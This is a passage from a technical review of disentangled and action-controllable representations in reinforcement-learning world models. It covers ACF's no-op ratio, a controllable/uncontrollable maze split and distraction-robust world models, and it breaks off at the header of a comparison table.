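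Painter and colleagues built a version of Forward-VAE for unlabelled ordered pairs of pictures. A second network takes both pictures and picks one of a set of candidate matrices. Its reward is how much closer the chosen matrix brings the first latent state to the second. In the wrap-around plane, the method reached a DCI score of 0.81, compared with Forward-VAE's 0.96. On dSprites it separated scale, rotation and two directions of movement, although it learned a cycle of four rotations instead of ten because some of the shapes look the same after a partial turn.

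The method depends on pictures that are one action apart, or at most a few, and its estimates of the rotations got worse as the gap grew. Photographic backgrounds also increased the average training time from 176 passes through the data to 919.

Background motion is a bigger problem, because a video doesn't show which changes the agent caused. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) studied methods that infer actions by compressing the change between frames, in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* In a simplified linear model, they found a close connection to PCA, which picks out the largest changes whatever their cause. On the grid with drifting brightness, such a method could label a change in the light as one of the agent's moves.

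*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proposes replacing action labels with a record of who was acting in each sequence, then using the differences between demonstrators to identify the hidden actions. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that even a small number of action labels substantially improved the recovered factors in experiments with distracting motion.

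## Finding controllable factors by comparing actions with doing nothing

An agent can find out which changes it causes by comparing what follows an action with what follows doing nothing. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues based Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF) on this comparison.

Their goal is to learn the state of a factored MDP from pixels. In symbols, the transition function of a factored MDP is

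T(s′|s, a) = ∏ T_i(s′_i | pa(s′_i), a).

Here s′_i is the next value of factor i, and its parents, pa(s′_i), are the current factors needed to predict it. Six factors with ten values each give a million possible states, so a full transition table needs 10¹² entries per action. If each factor has only two parents, six tables of 10 × 10 × 10 entries are enough, which is 6,000 entries in total. Planning and learning algorithms have used this structure since the 1990s, but they need a person to specify the factors.

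### The lamp and the no-op ratio

Take the desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues let it occasionally turn on or change colour by itself. Suppose the lamp is off and set to warm light, each property changes by itself 5% of the time, and each switch changes its own property 95% of the time. If the two properties change independently, the next state has these probabilities:

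| Next state | Power switch | Doing nothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, warm | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 19 |
| On, cold | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 19 |
| Off, warm | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 1/19 |
| Off, cold | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 1/19 |

The ratio depends on whether the lamp ends up on, but not on its colour. The power switch doesn't affect the chance of a colour change, so that chance appears in both columns and cancels.

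The general derivation has the same form. Let a₀ be the no-op, the action of doing nothing. An action a changes the behaviour of some factors, and the rest do what they would have done under a₀:

T(s′|s, a) = ∏_affected T(s′_i|s, a) × ∏_unaffected T(s′_j|s, a₀).

The agent sees only a picture x′ of the next state. If the rendering is smooth and invertible, the probability density of the picture equals that of the state times a volume factor V(x′), which accounts for how far the rendering stretches or squeezes the space around x′. The agent doesn't know V, but V is the same for every action. If a affects only factor k in state s, then

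T(x′|x, a) / T(x′|x, a₀) = [V(x′) T(s′|s, a)] / [V(x′) T(s′|s, a₀)] = T(s′_k|s, a) / T(s′_k|s, a₀).

The unknown rendering and the unaffected factors both cancel in the ratio, so the agent can use images alone to estimate a quantity that depends on the next value of just one factor. Changes that happen by themselves, such as a brightening background, lower selectivity but also cancel in the ratio.

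The ratio also shows whether a code mixes factors. For the square on the grid, the ratio for a step right varies only with the next x. If the encoder rotates the code by 45 degrees, x depends on both latent dimensions, and so does the ratio. ACF needs a code in which each action's ratio varies with a single latent dimension.

### Energies and losses

ACF trains an encoder without a decoder. For each latent dimension i, a small network called an energy function outputs a score E_i(z′_i, a, z), which is higher the more plausible the next value z′_i is after action a in latent state z. The scores add up to a transition model:

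T(z′|z, a) ∝ exp(Σ E_i(z′_i, a, z)).

Each energy function receives only one of the next latent values, so the model has the product form of a factored MDP. The logarithm of the no-op ratio is Σ [E_i(z′_i, a, z) − E_i(z′_i, a₀, z)] plus a term that does not depend on z′.

Three losses train the encoder and the energies together:

- For the forward loss, the model has to pick the true next state out of all the next states in a batch of 128 transitions.
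- For the inverse loss, it has to identify the action from the latent states before and after.
- For the ratio loss, each action has a classifier that uses the log ratio to decide whether a transition came from that action.

A fourth loss trains a network to estimate the agent's policy, so that the ratios can be corrected for how often the agent takes each action. Without this correction, if the agent pressed the power switch three times as often as it waited, the classifier for that switch would add log 3 to the log ratio.

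The forward and inverse losses preserve the information needed to predict the effects of actions, but they do not align the latent dimensions with the factors. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for linear worlds with Gaussian noise. If the agent's actions vary enough in every state and the world is predictable enough, a model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action recovers the true state only up to a rotation or reflection.

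Alignment must therefore come from another source, most likely the ratio loss. The derivation of this loss compares an action only with doing nothing, but the classifiers also treat transitions from all the other actions as counterexamples. With more than two actions, the best classifier therefore no longer outputs the no-op ratio.

Suppose the agent uses the two switches and the no-op equally often. If the lamp comes on and stays warm, the odds that the agent pressed the power switch are 0.9025 to 0.05, or about 18 to 1. If it comes on and turns cold, the colour switch explains this equally well, so the odds fall to about 1 to 1. The classifier for the power switch can now predict better by using the colour as well.

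### A guarantee that depends on a sparse solution

The identifiability theorem has four main conditions:

- The true states form one connected region, and the rendering and the encoder are both smooth and invertible.
- For every factor, some action makes it behave differently from how it would under the no-op.
- The energies match the true log-probabilities of the next latent values.
- For each action, the difference E_i(z′_i, a, z) − E_i(z′_i, a₀, z) varies with z′_i for at most one latent dimension i.

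If all four hold, each latent dimension is an invertible function of one true factor.

The proof compares the ratio written in terms of the true factors with the same ratio written in terms of the latent dimensions. For a step right, the ratio varies with only one true factor, x, and, by the fourth condition, with only one latent dimension, say z₁. A small change in y leaves the ratio unchanged, so it must also leave z₁ unchanged. Therefore z₁ depends on x alone. The same argument works for every other factor, using an action that affects it. Because the encoder is smooth and invertible, z₁ cannot track x in one part of a connected region and y in another.

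The fourth condition, sparsity, concerns the trained network, not the world. The theorem shows that a sparse solution is correct, but not that training will find one. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the ratio loss encourages sparsity because the classifiers compete. Each one can best distinguish its action from the others by relying on the latent dimension that its action affects.

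A simple case shows why the conjecture needs more support. Suppose a step right adds 1 to x, a step up adds 1 to y, and both coordinates receive independent Gaussian noise with the same variance σ². This noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so separate energies for the rotated dimensions u and v still describe the transitions exactly. The log ratio for a step right is (2d − 1)/(2σ²), where d is the change in x. In the rotated code, d equals (Δu + Δv)/√2, so the log ratio is the sum of one term for u and one for v. All the losses can be as low for the rotated code as for (x, y), although the rotated code is not sparse.

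*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* gives a more general example. A rotated model fits the data as well as the true model, but an action that moves one true factor moves every latent dimension of the rotated model.

If ACF learns (x, y) in such a world, minimising these losses can't be the only reason. Another may be the limited range of the latent values. ACF keeps each value between −1 and 1 and adds noise during training. A square field can fill this range when its sides line up with the latent axes, but it must shrink to fit when rotated, which makes the same noise more harmful.

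Most of the test worlds also break the theorem's other conditions. The four possible values of an agent's heading do not form a connected region, and neither do a door's two states, open and closed. When a taxi moves with a passenger on board, one action changes two factors at once.

### Actions as interventions

Causal representation learning studies a more general version of the problem, where the goal is to recover hidden variables that may influence one another. It compares ordinary data with data from interventions, which change how some of the variables behave. In ACF, the no-op supplies the ordinary data and every other action is an intervention. These interventions are "soft", meaning they change a factor's probabilities without necessarily removing its dependence on other factors.

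Guarantees in this field usually require several strong assumptions. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list some common ones: each intervention affects exactly one variable, removes the influence of that variable's causes and comes in a matched pair. They show that weaker assumptions are still enough to separate the variables that the interventions affect, as a group, from the rest.

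The method most similar to ACF is DMS, introduced in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021). Like ACF, it allows actions to be interventions with unknown targets. While learning the latent state, DMS learns a graph of which actions and past factors affect each factor. Its objective explicitly encourages sparsity by penalising every link in the graph. Lachapelle and colleagues describe their theory as, loosely speaking, a formal justification for the 2017 work on independently controllable factors.

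Their theorem can apply even when each action affects several factors. Suppose one action affects factors 1 and 2, a second affects 1 and 3, and a third affects 2 and 3. Factor 1 is then the only one that both the first and second actions affect, and similar overlaps single out the other two. However, the graph is the same in every state, which is a problem for an agent whose "forward" action changes x when it faces east and y when it faces north. ACF lets the affected factor depend on the state.

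*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that mixing can also be ruled out, and d factors recovered, without sparsity if there are 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects. Two factors would need five actions. With Gaussian noise, the actions must also change the amount of noise, not just the average outcome, so ordinary moves with constant noise do not qualify.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the average correlation between latent dimensions and their matching factors rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty. They also show that a model can retain information about the state without separating its factors well. In one visual control task, PLDM, an existing world model, kept almost all the state information, with an R² of 0.989 for a nonlinear probe, but its matched correlation was only 0.485.

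### Results in four small worlds

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested ACF on 32 × 32 pixel images of four simulated worlds:

- In Grid2D, the agent moves up, down, left and right in a continuous plane.
- In FourRooms, it turns and moves relative to its heading.
- In Taxi, it picks up a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid and drives to one of four goals.
- In DoorKey, it has to collect a key and open a door.

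Each experiment used 150,000 transitions, collected to cover the possible states and actions. Every method had the same tuning budget and ran with five seeds.

The experiments compare ACF with three baselines. Generalised contrastive learning (GCL) comes from research on nonlinear ICA, and DMS is Lachapelle and colleagues' method. The third, Markov state abstractions ("Markov" in the table), learns to predict forwards and to identify actions but is not designed to separate factors. None of the baselines was a beta-VAE, so the experiments do not show whether using actions separates factors better than relying on statistical independence in these environments.

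To score a method, the researchers trained a predictor of each true factor from each latent dimension and recorded its R². They then paired dimensions with factors to maximize the average R² of the pairs. Some factors are naturally correlated (a passenger in the taxi is always where the taxi is), so the researchers corrected the scores for this. If the other true factors predict a factor with an R² of b, its corrected score is (R² − b)/(1 − b), or zero if that is negative. With b = 0.4, for example, an R² of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

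In the table, the first number is the average for matched pairs, which should be 1. The second is the largest score for any unmatched pair, which measures leakage and should be 0.

| World | ACF | GCL | DMS | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.87 |
| FourRooms | 0.79 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Taxi | 0.64 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.28 / 0.31 |
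| DoorKey | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.22 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.31 |

ACF has the highest matched score in all four worlds, but its lead is large only in FourRooms. GCL does almost as well in Grid2D, and its 95% confidence intervals overlap with ACF's in Taxi and DoorKey. In FourRooms, DMS had trouble converging, which Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues attribute to its fixed graph. Its leakage there was zero only because its latent dimensions predicted none of the factors.

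ACF's weakest result is on DoorKey, where its matched score is only about 0.5 and its leakage of 0.71 is the highest of the four methods. A latent dimension that seems to represent one factor could therefore also contain a good deal of information about another.

ACF has a clearer lead in DoorKey on a second test. The researchers trained a predictor on the whole latent state, replaced one dimension at a time with its average, and measured how much worse the predictions became. This shows what each dimension contributes that the others do not. ACF scored 0.47 for modularity and 0.48 for compactness, compared with 0.27 and 0.29 for GCL.

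### Conflicting scores and the small effect of the ratio loss

ACF's DoorKey scores also vary within the paper. The matched score is 0.49 in the main results, 0.55 before the correction for natural correlations, and 0.57 in a test of the separate losses. Leakage is 0.71, 0.65 and 0.25, respectively.

The correction can explain why the matched score fell from 0.55 to 0.49, but not why leakage rose from 0.65 to 0.71, because the corrected score cannot exceed the original R² unless b is negative. The 0.25 figure probably uses a different definition. It already appears in the October 2025 version of the paper, which averaged the largest leaks for the individual factors instead of reporting the single largest one. That version also labels the uncertainties as standard deviations, while the 2026 version labels the same numbers as 95% confidence intervals. Comparisons within a table are therefore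 safer than those between tables.

The test of the separate losses consisted of removing them one at a time in DoorKey:

| Version | Matched score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Without the policy loss | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Removing the ratio loss, the method's distinctive part, lowers the matched score by only 0.06. The reported uncertainties of the two versions overlap, and leakage is slightly lower without the ratio loss. Removing the forward loss lowers the score by 0.37. A version that combined the Markov baseline's forward and inverse losses with ACF's separate energies scored 0.49. The original Markov baseline scored at most 0.16 in DoorKey, so much of the improvement over it seems to come from giving each latent dimension its own energy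 function.

Comparing actions with the no-op may still be useful. To identify which action took place, a model has to compare the energies for every possible action, including the no-op, so the inverse loss already trains the same ratios. A clearer test would remove both losses, but none of the published versions does that.

### Planning in the taxi world

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also tested whether the learned factors make a better world model. They froze each encoder trained on Taxi, then trained models to predict the next latent state and the reward. One kind of model used the whole latent state for every prediction. The other used only the dependencies between factors found by ENCO, a method for discovering causal links. For comparison, they trained the same models on an expert representation, the true factors chosen by hand.

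Two simple planners then used the models to choose actions. Random shooting generates many random action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The cross-entropy method repeats this, each time sampling new sequences similar to the best ones so far.

The expert representation gave the best returns with both planners, and ACF came second. The models built with ENCO also did significantly better on ACF's latent state than on those of the other learned methods. We would expect this if separating factors helps, because ENCO looks for links between individual dimensions and finds little when every dimension mixes several factors.

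ACF had a higher prediction error than GCL over ten-step rollouts, and the expert representation had the lowest. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that GCL may lose information that matters for the task. A latent state that leaves out the passenger, for example, could be easy to predict but useless for planning. If so, ACF's advantage in planning may come partly from keeping more information, not only from separating it. The test also covers only one small world.

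### When acting and waiting look the same

ACF can learn only from effects that are visible at the next step. Turning on a heater barely changes the next temperature reading, so the ratio stays close to 1 and provides little training signal. Delayed effects are also the main reason Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues left continuous actions for later work. Their formulation does not rule out such actions, but a push on a cart, for example, changes its speed first and its position only later.

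The theorem also assumes that each image the encoder receives determines the whole state by itself, so the guarantee does not hold under partial observation, for example when a key is hidden behind a wall.

Factors that the agent cannot control cancel from the ratio by design. The latent state may still encode them. For example, a door stays in one place throughout a game, so encoding its position helps the forward loss match each state with the next. But the ratio does not separate these factors from one another. In DoorKey, ACF did not identify the door's vertical position, while DMS partly recovered the uncontrollable factors because it also uses sparse links between factors over time.

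Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues argue that the door's position need not be disentangled, even though the agent has to perceive it to open the door. An entangled representation may be enough for the agent, but a person who wants to check whether the model has the door in the right place would still need a way to read the door's position from the representation.

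## Splitting a maze into what the agent controls and what it does not

Action-Controllable Factorization leaves the factors that an agent cannot change mixed together. In a study that first appeared in 2022, Kooi and colleagues gave those factors their own part of the latent state, mainly so that people could read it. Two of their three test environments were mazes, where the agent controls its position but not the walls.

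In 2018, Sawada made a similar division using one network for the agent and another for the obstacles, but he had to train the agent network alone first. When he skipped this step in a scene with several obstacles, the agent network's features still followed the agent's coordinates, with correlations as high as 0.996. However, the obstacle network was drawing the agent, a mistake that the correlations alone would not have revealed. Kooi and colleagues instead use the actions to decide which part a factor belongs in.

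### A latent state that looks like a map

The study builds on an earlier model with an undivided latent state. In *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, François-Lavet, Precup and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder on 5,000 random moves in one small labyrinth without rewards. The encoder reduced each picture from 2,304 brightness values (48 × 48 pixels) to a latent state of two numbers. When plotted, the latent states formed a map of the labyrinth. t-SNE, a standard plotting method that groups pictures by how similar they look, produced no such map because it does not use information about which positions a move connects.

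The same researchers also tried assigning a meaning to the first latent dimension by hand. They added a loss that favoured codes in which a chosen action increased that dimension's value. This made the plot easier to read, but someone has to decide in advance which action to pair with which dimension.

Two numbers are enough for a single labyrinth because its walls stay the same, so the transition model can learn them. When the walls differ from game to game, the latent state has to describe them too. For a large collection of random labyrinths, François-Lavet and colleagues used three 8 × 8 grids of numbers, or 192 numbers in total, which is far too many to plot as a map. Splitting the state could preserve the small map of positions by storing the walls separately.

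### Two predictors, only one of which receives the action

Write z_c for the controllable part of the latent state, z_u for the uncontrollable part and a for the action. Kooi and colleagues train a separate predictor for each part:

next z_c ≈ P_c(z_c, z_u, a)

next z_u ≈ P_u(z_u)

Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and what the encoder outputs for the actual next picture.

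P_c needs the walls as input because they determine whether a move succeeds. Suppose the agent is in column 3 and presses "right", and column 4 is free in half of the mazes and blocked in the other half. If P_c received only the position and the action, its best prediction would be column 3.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. If it also receives the walls, it can predict the correct column every time. The walls do not depend on the agent, so P_u needs neither z_c nor the action.

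The missing action is what pushes the agent's position out of z_u. If the agent moves at random in open space, its x coordinate rises by 1 a quarter of the time, falls by 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same. Without the action, the best guess is that x will not change. The smallest possible errors are these:

| Factor | Stored in z_c | Stored in z_u |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's x coordinate | 0 | 0.5 |
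| Walls | 0 | 0 |

Position is easier to predict in z_c, so training favours putting it there. This depends on the agent behaving unpredictably. If the agent always walked to the right, P_u could predict its position without receiving the action, and putting position in z_c would no longer reduce the error.

The walls stay the same throughout a game, so they are equally easy to predict in either part. These two losses alone therefore do not keep the walls out of z_c.

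Position could also get back into z_u. P_c takes z_u as an input, and training normally passes prediction error back through all inputs, so the encoder could learn to store a second copy of the position in z_u wherever that made P_c more accurate. Kooi and colleagues stop the gradient from P_c to z_u, so P_c can use z_u but its errors do not change how the encoder computes it.

Information about the walls helps P_c, but the stopped gradient means that P_c's loss can no longer train the encoder to put that information in z_u, so another loss has to do it.

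### Preventing collapse and leakage

Both prediction losses have a trivial solution. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every picture, the model can predict the next latent state with zero error. An autoencoder avoids this collapse because it has to reproduce the picture, but this model has no decoder.

Kooi and colleagues reuse a contrastive loss from the 2018 model. For two latent states z and z′ from different pictures, its basic form is

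exp(−C ‖z − z′‖),

where C is a constant, set to 5 in the 2018 experiments. The loss is 1 when the two states are identical, 0.37 when they are 0.2 apart and less than 0.01 when they are 1 apart. Minimising it spreads the states out, and in the 2018 model a further penalty kept the numbers from growing far beyond the range −1 to 1. François-Lavet and colleagues tried replacing their contrastive loss with image reconstruction and found that the latent states were no longer diverse enough.

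The contrastive loss also pushes the encoder to represent the walls. Two pictures may show the agent in the same square of two different mazes, so that only the walls distinguish them. If the latent state held only the agent's position, both pictures would have the same code and the loss would be at its maximum.

But the encoder could still use z_c to tell the mazes apart, for example by putting the map of positions in a different place for each maze. The effect of a step to the right would still be predictable, but a person would need to know which maze they were looking at to read the position. Kooi and colleagues remove this leakage with an adversarial loss. They train another network to predict z_u from z_c, and train the encoder to make that network fail.

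Suppose z_u labels four mazes as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. If z_c reveals the maze, the adversary's error can be zero. If z_c contains no information about the maze, the adversary's best prediction is the average, 0, which gives a mean squared error of 0.56. The encoder gets closest to the second case by using one map of positions for all four mazes.

The adversarial loss can't remove all information about the maze from z_c, because the mazes have different free squares. If a square is free in only one of the four mazes, knowing that the agent is on it identifies the maze. The position is correct and belongs in z_c, but the adversarial loss still penalises it. A strong adversarial loss could therefore distort the map.

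### What a person sees in the plots

The first environment has four fixed mazes with 119 observations in total, or about 30 positions per maze. Kooi and colleagues gave the controllable part of the latent state two dimensions and the uncontrollable part one, so the whole state fits in a three-dimensional plot. The uncontrollable dimension separates the mazes into layers, and the two controllable dimensions arrange the agent's positions within each layer like a floor plan. A person can therefore tell from a point in the plot which maze the agent is in and where it is in that maze.

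In the catcher game, the agent moves a paddle left and right to catch a falling ball. The controllable part of the representation tracks the paddle, and the uncontrollable part tracks the ball. Unlike the maze walls, the ball moves during the game, so P_u has to learn how the ball moves instead of copying its input.

The third environment draws from over 25 million random mazes. With four mazes, the encoder can give each one a label that doesn't encode where its walls are. Such labels are much less useful here, because the agent will keep encountering new mazes and the predictor needs information about which squares are blocked. Just identifying one of 25 million mazes takes about 25 bits, so the uncontrollable part has to hold much more information than before. The controllable part can remain a small map of positions.

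The plots are good evidence that the division worked in these environments, because a mixed latent state would not produce one map that applies across mazes. But they don't show that each controllable number is a coordinate, since a rotated floor plan would allow equally accurate predictions. This hardly matters for a two-dimensional map, which a viewer can rotate mentally. If the controllable part had six dimensions, it would be a problem, because nobody could see the whole map at once and they would have to read the numbers individually.

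### Learning and planning in random mazes

Kooi and colleagues then trained an agent on a task in the random mazes, using the latent state. They compared this with end-to-end training, which uses the reward to train both the encoder and the way the agent chooses actions. The two performed about equally well, but end-to-end training produced an unreadable latent state.

So the split did not noticeably hurt performance in this environment, but it did not help much by itself either. An agent with an unreadable latent state could choose its moves just as well.

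Planning did improve the results. The method comes from the 2018 model, which combines a transition model with a Q-network, a network that estimates the total future reward after each action. At every move, the agent does the following:

1. Encode the current picture.
2. Predict the latent state and reward that would follow each of the most promising actions.
3. Repeat this from each predicted state until the chosen depth.
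4. Work backwards to find the best return available after each first action.
5. Add up the estimates from all depths and take the action with the highest total.

With four moves and a depth of 3, a full search covers 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 predicted states. Kooi and colleagues ran this search only in the controllable part. The walls do not move, so the planner can keep z_u fixed and update only the agent's position. A person could plot the predicted positions on the map to see which routes the planner evaluates.

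Planning may have helped even without splitting the state. François-Lavet and colleagues had already found in their own random labyrinths that planning at depths of 1, 3 and 6 with an unsplit latent state made better use of limited data than learning without a model. Measuring the effect of the split would require comparing the same planner on divided and undivided states of similar size. Planning in the controllable part alone would also be less suitable for catcher, where the ball keeps falling while the paddle moves, so the planner would have to use P_u as well.

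### Why predicting the action did poorly

Kooi and colleagues got poor results in random mazes when they trained an encoder with inverse prediction, which means identifying the action from its effect on the latent state. Inverse prediction is also one of ACF's losses, and it seems like a natural way to find controllable factors.

The likely reason is that inverse prediction makes little use of the walls. If the agent's position changes from column 3 to column 4, the action was "right" wherever the walls are. The walls help only when a move fails. For example, if the agent stayed where it was and its only neighbouring wall was on the right, the action must have been "right". Walls further away do not help, although the agent needs to know where they are to choose a route.

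Inverse prediction can also merge states that are far apart. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that moves forwards or backwards around a ring of six states. If the encoder merges each state with the one opposite, three latent states remain. Any pair of successive latent states still determines the direction of the move, so the inverse model makes no errors, even though the latent states don't distinguish one side of the ring from the other.

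Adding a forward model would not fix this merger, because a step forwards from a merged state always leads to the same next merged state. If we number the states from 1 to 6, the missing information is whether the agent's number is odd or even. This alternates with every step whatever the agent does, so it is uncontrollable by the definition of control, but we still need it to locate the agent. The two-part model could store it in z_u, where P_u could predict it without the action.

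In other cases, a forward model does fix the problem. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) describes a world where the agent chooses left or right in one state and its actions then have no effect until it returns there. The only past action that can be inferred from two states on the left-hand path is that the agent went left, so a method trained to recover past actions merges them. The merged state has more than one possible successor, so the model can't predict where the agent will be a few moves later. Adding a loss for predicting the next latent state forces the encoder to separate the two. Levine and colleagues proved that combining this loss with inverse prediction over enough steps recovers a correct controllable state for a large class of worlds, if the controllable state changes deterministically and the agent has unlimited data.

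*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trains an encoder with both a forward loss and a one-step inverse loss, using the inverse loss to prevent collapse. In a world with one controllable dot and one that moves at random, the latent state kept only the controllable dot. On a robot task with a cube, planning succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% when a loss that spreads out the latent states replaced the inverse loss.

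One of their tasks has two rooms with a wall between them. The plotted latent states form a map of the agent's positions, with an empty band where the wall is. The wall is the same in every game, so the transition model can learn its location and the encoder does not have to describe it. The transition model can't do this for millions of different mazes, which may be why inverse prediction succeeded in one study and failed in the other. Ivashkov and colleagues also warn that their approach may fail when different actions have the same visible effect. For example, an agent in the corner of a maze stays in place whichever of the two walls it pushes against.

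### Testing the claim that the latent state is interpretable

Kooi and colleagues chose their hyperparameters partly by looking at the plots. This is reasonable if the goal is a readable plot, but it means the published examples came from a search for readable ones. Choosing this way also requires someone who can recognise a good plot. In a maze, anyone can see whether the plot resembles a floor plan, but a robot in a kitchen might have dozens of controllable factors, and it's unclear what a good plot of those would look like.

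They also used knowledge of the environment to set the sizes of the two parts, which the method does not determine by itself. Two controllable dimensions suit an agent that moves on a plane, and one uncontrollable dimension is enough to tell four mazes apart. If the controllable part had only one dimension, the encoder would have to map the floor plan onto a line, and neighbouring squares could end up far apart. With too many dimensions, the adversarial loss would have to constrain more of them, and the representation might no longer fit in a plot.

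The study also did not test whether other people could read the plots. The researchers judged the plots themselves, and they knew what the latent state was supposed to contain. A simple test would show people points from the latent space and ask which square the agent is in, which maze it is in and whether a move to the right will succeed. A harder test would include cases where the model is wrong and ask people to find them. The plots suggest that people would do well on the first test in the small mazes. They give much less reason to expect success on the second, because a neat layout shows how the encoder arranges positions but not how often P_c makes mistakes.

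The comparison with end-to-end training is incomplete in a similar way. A plot of the end-to-end model's latent state was unreadable, but a probe might have recovered the agent's position from that state.

### Factors that are only partly controllable

Kooi and colleagues acknowledge that controllability may be a spectrum, but their model has only two parts. A box that the agent can push depends on the action only at some moments. P_u cannot predict the pushes, so the box would have to go into the controllable part, along with everything else the agent might affect. In a cluttered room, the controllable part could become almost as hard to read as an undivided state.

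Later models also give the action to only some parts of the latent state, and Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a large pretrained video model in *CausalDreamer*. In *DWM*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) divide the change in the state instead of the state itself. They argue that a strict division of the state works poorly when the agent and the world move the same object, such as a block that slides down a slope while the agent pushes it. They define the world's effect as the average change that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and the action's effect as the rest. If the block would have slid 2 centimetres by itself but moved 5, the action accounts for 3.

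They tested this on a block-pushing task with a constant sideways pull. An existing world model reached its goal in 94% of attempts without the pull but only 32% with it. Adding examples in which the agent did nothing did not help. Training the model to separate the agent's effects from the pull's raised its success rate only to 44%. The separation applies to predicted changes, so it does not by itself show where the latent state represents the block.

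Kooi and colleagues suggest that people could use a readable latent state to impose safety constraints, though they did not test this. In the maze, someone could mark a region of the map as forbidden, and the planner could reject any route whose predicted positions enter it. This would be easier with a two-dimensional map than with 192 unlabelled numbers. But the planner would check the agent's predicted positions, not its real ones. If P_c wrongly predicted that a wall would stop the agent, the planner could approve a move into the forbidden region.

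## Disentangled world models in visually distracting environments

Almost everything in the images of the mazes that Kooi and colleagues used mattered to the agent, but a robot's camera also picks up irrelevant details such as shadows, passing people and changes in the light. A world model that represents everything in one mixed state can plan badly when the surroundings change, even if the task stays the same. Several groups have therefore built disentanglement into larger world models. They mainly want more robust agents and mostly measure performance, although some also describe their models as interpretable.

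### Disentangled encoders and divided states

One approach is to train a disentangled encoder before the agent learns its task. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal et al., 2017) trained a beta-VAE on images collected without any reward and froze its encoder. Agents then learned to act on the encoder's latent states and were tested in changed surroundings without further training. In one 3D game, the agent learned to collect cans and avoid hats in a green room, then had to do the same in a pink one. The encoder, but not the agent, had already been trained on images of every object in both rooms. Across tasks and learning algorithms, the median improvement over the baseline agents was 2.7-fold.

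An encoder trained on the same images with a lower β, which mixed the factors, gave worse results. Among encoders trained with different values of β, the disentanglement score correlated with performance in the new room (r = 0.6). This is evidence that separation can help an agent, but changing β also changes how much information the encoder keeps. For the robot arm, the separated encoder used 8 of its 32 latent dimensions and the mixed one used all 32, so some of the benefit may have come from discarding details. An encoder can also discard too much. In the 3D game, a β high enough to separate the factors made the objects vanish from the reconstructions, so Higgins and colleagues trained the decoder to match another network's features instead of pixels.

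DARLA has no transition model, so it is not a world model. A second approach divides the state of a complete world model, much as Kooi and colleagues did. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends Dreamer, an agent that learns its policy from rollouts in its own world model. Iso-Dream has one branch that receives the action, one that does not, and a third for the static background. Each branch generates its own image, and learned masks determine which branch supplies each pixel. An inverse-prediction loss encourages the first branch to represent what the agent controls.

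Pan and colleagues tested Iso-Dream on simulated robots with moving videos behind them. On a walking task, it scored 911 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 655 for DreamerV2, a later version of Dreamer. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, its lead was smaller, at 800 to 755. In driving, other cars matter to the task, so the policy can also use the action-free branch's forecasts of where they will be. Because the branches produce separate images, a person can at least see which moving objects each one represents.

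Controllability alone does not determine what an agent can ignore. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, also consider whether a factor affects the reward, now or later. For a driver, this gives four categories:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The car's speed and position | The music in the car |
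| Uncontrollable | Other cars and the weather | Distant scenery |

Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, chooses actions using only the factors that are both controllable and relevant to reward. This is safe when the uncontrollable factors change the reward by the same amount whatever the agent does. For example, rain that slows every route equally does not change which route is best. However, the best way to steer can depend on a car in the next lane, which the agent does not control, so Liu and colleagues argue that the agent needs all the reward-relevant factors, controllable or not. A 2024 comparison in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* found that Denoised MDPs had variable results and only moderate performance with distracting backgrounds.

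Liu and colleagues proved that their method, IFactor, can recover each of the four categories as a block, up to an invertible transformation within the block. The guarantee rules out mixing the car's speed with the scenery, but not with the car's position, because speed and position belong to the same block. This is enough to remove distractions, but someone who wants to read the speed would still have to find it inside the block.

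Ignoring a distraction also works only if the task stays visible. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that learns without rewards and uses only the controllable part of its state for control. The paper acknowledges that this approach works for irrelevant background pixels or noise, but not when something blocks the view of the task.

Four newer systems differ in what they separate and what information they need to do it. They are DisWM, introduced in *Disentangled World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025); FactorWorld, introduced in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026); CausalDreamer, by Jha and colleagues; and DWM, by Zhang and colleagues.

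| System | Information used in training | What it separates | In use after training? | How the researchers checked the separation |
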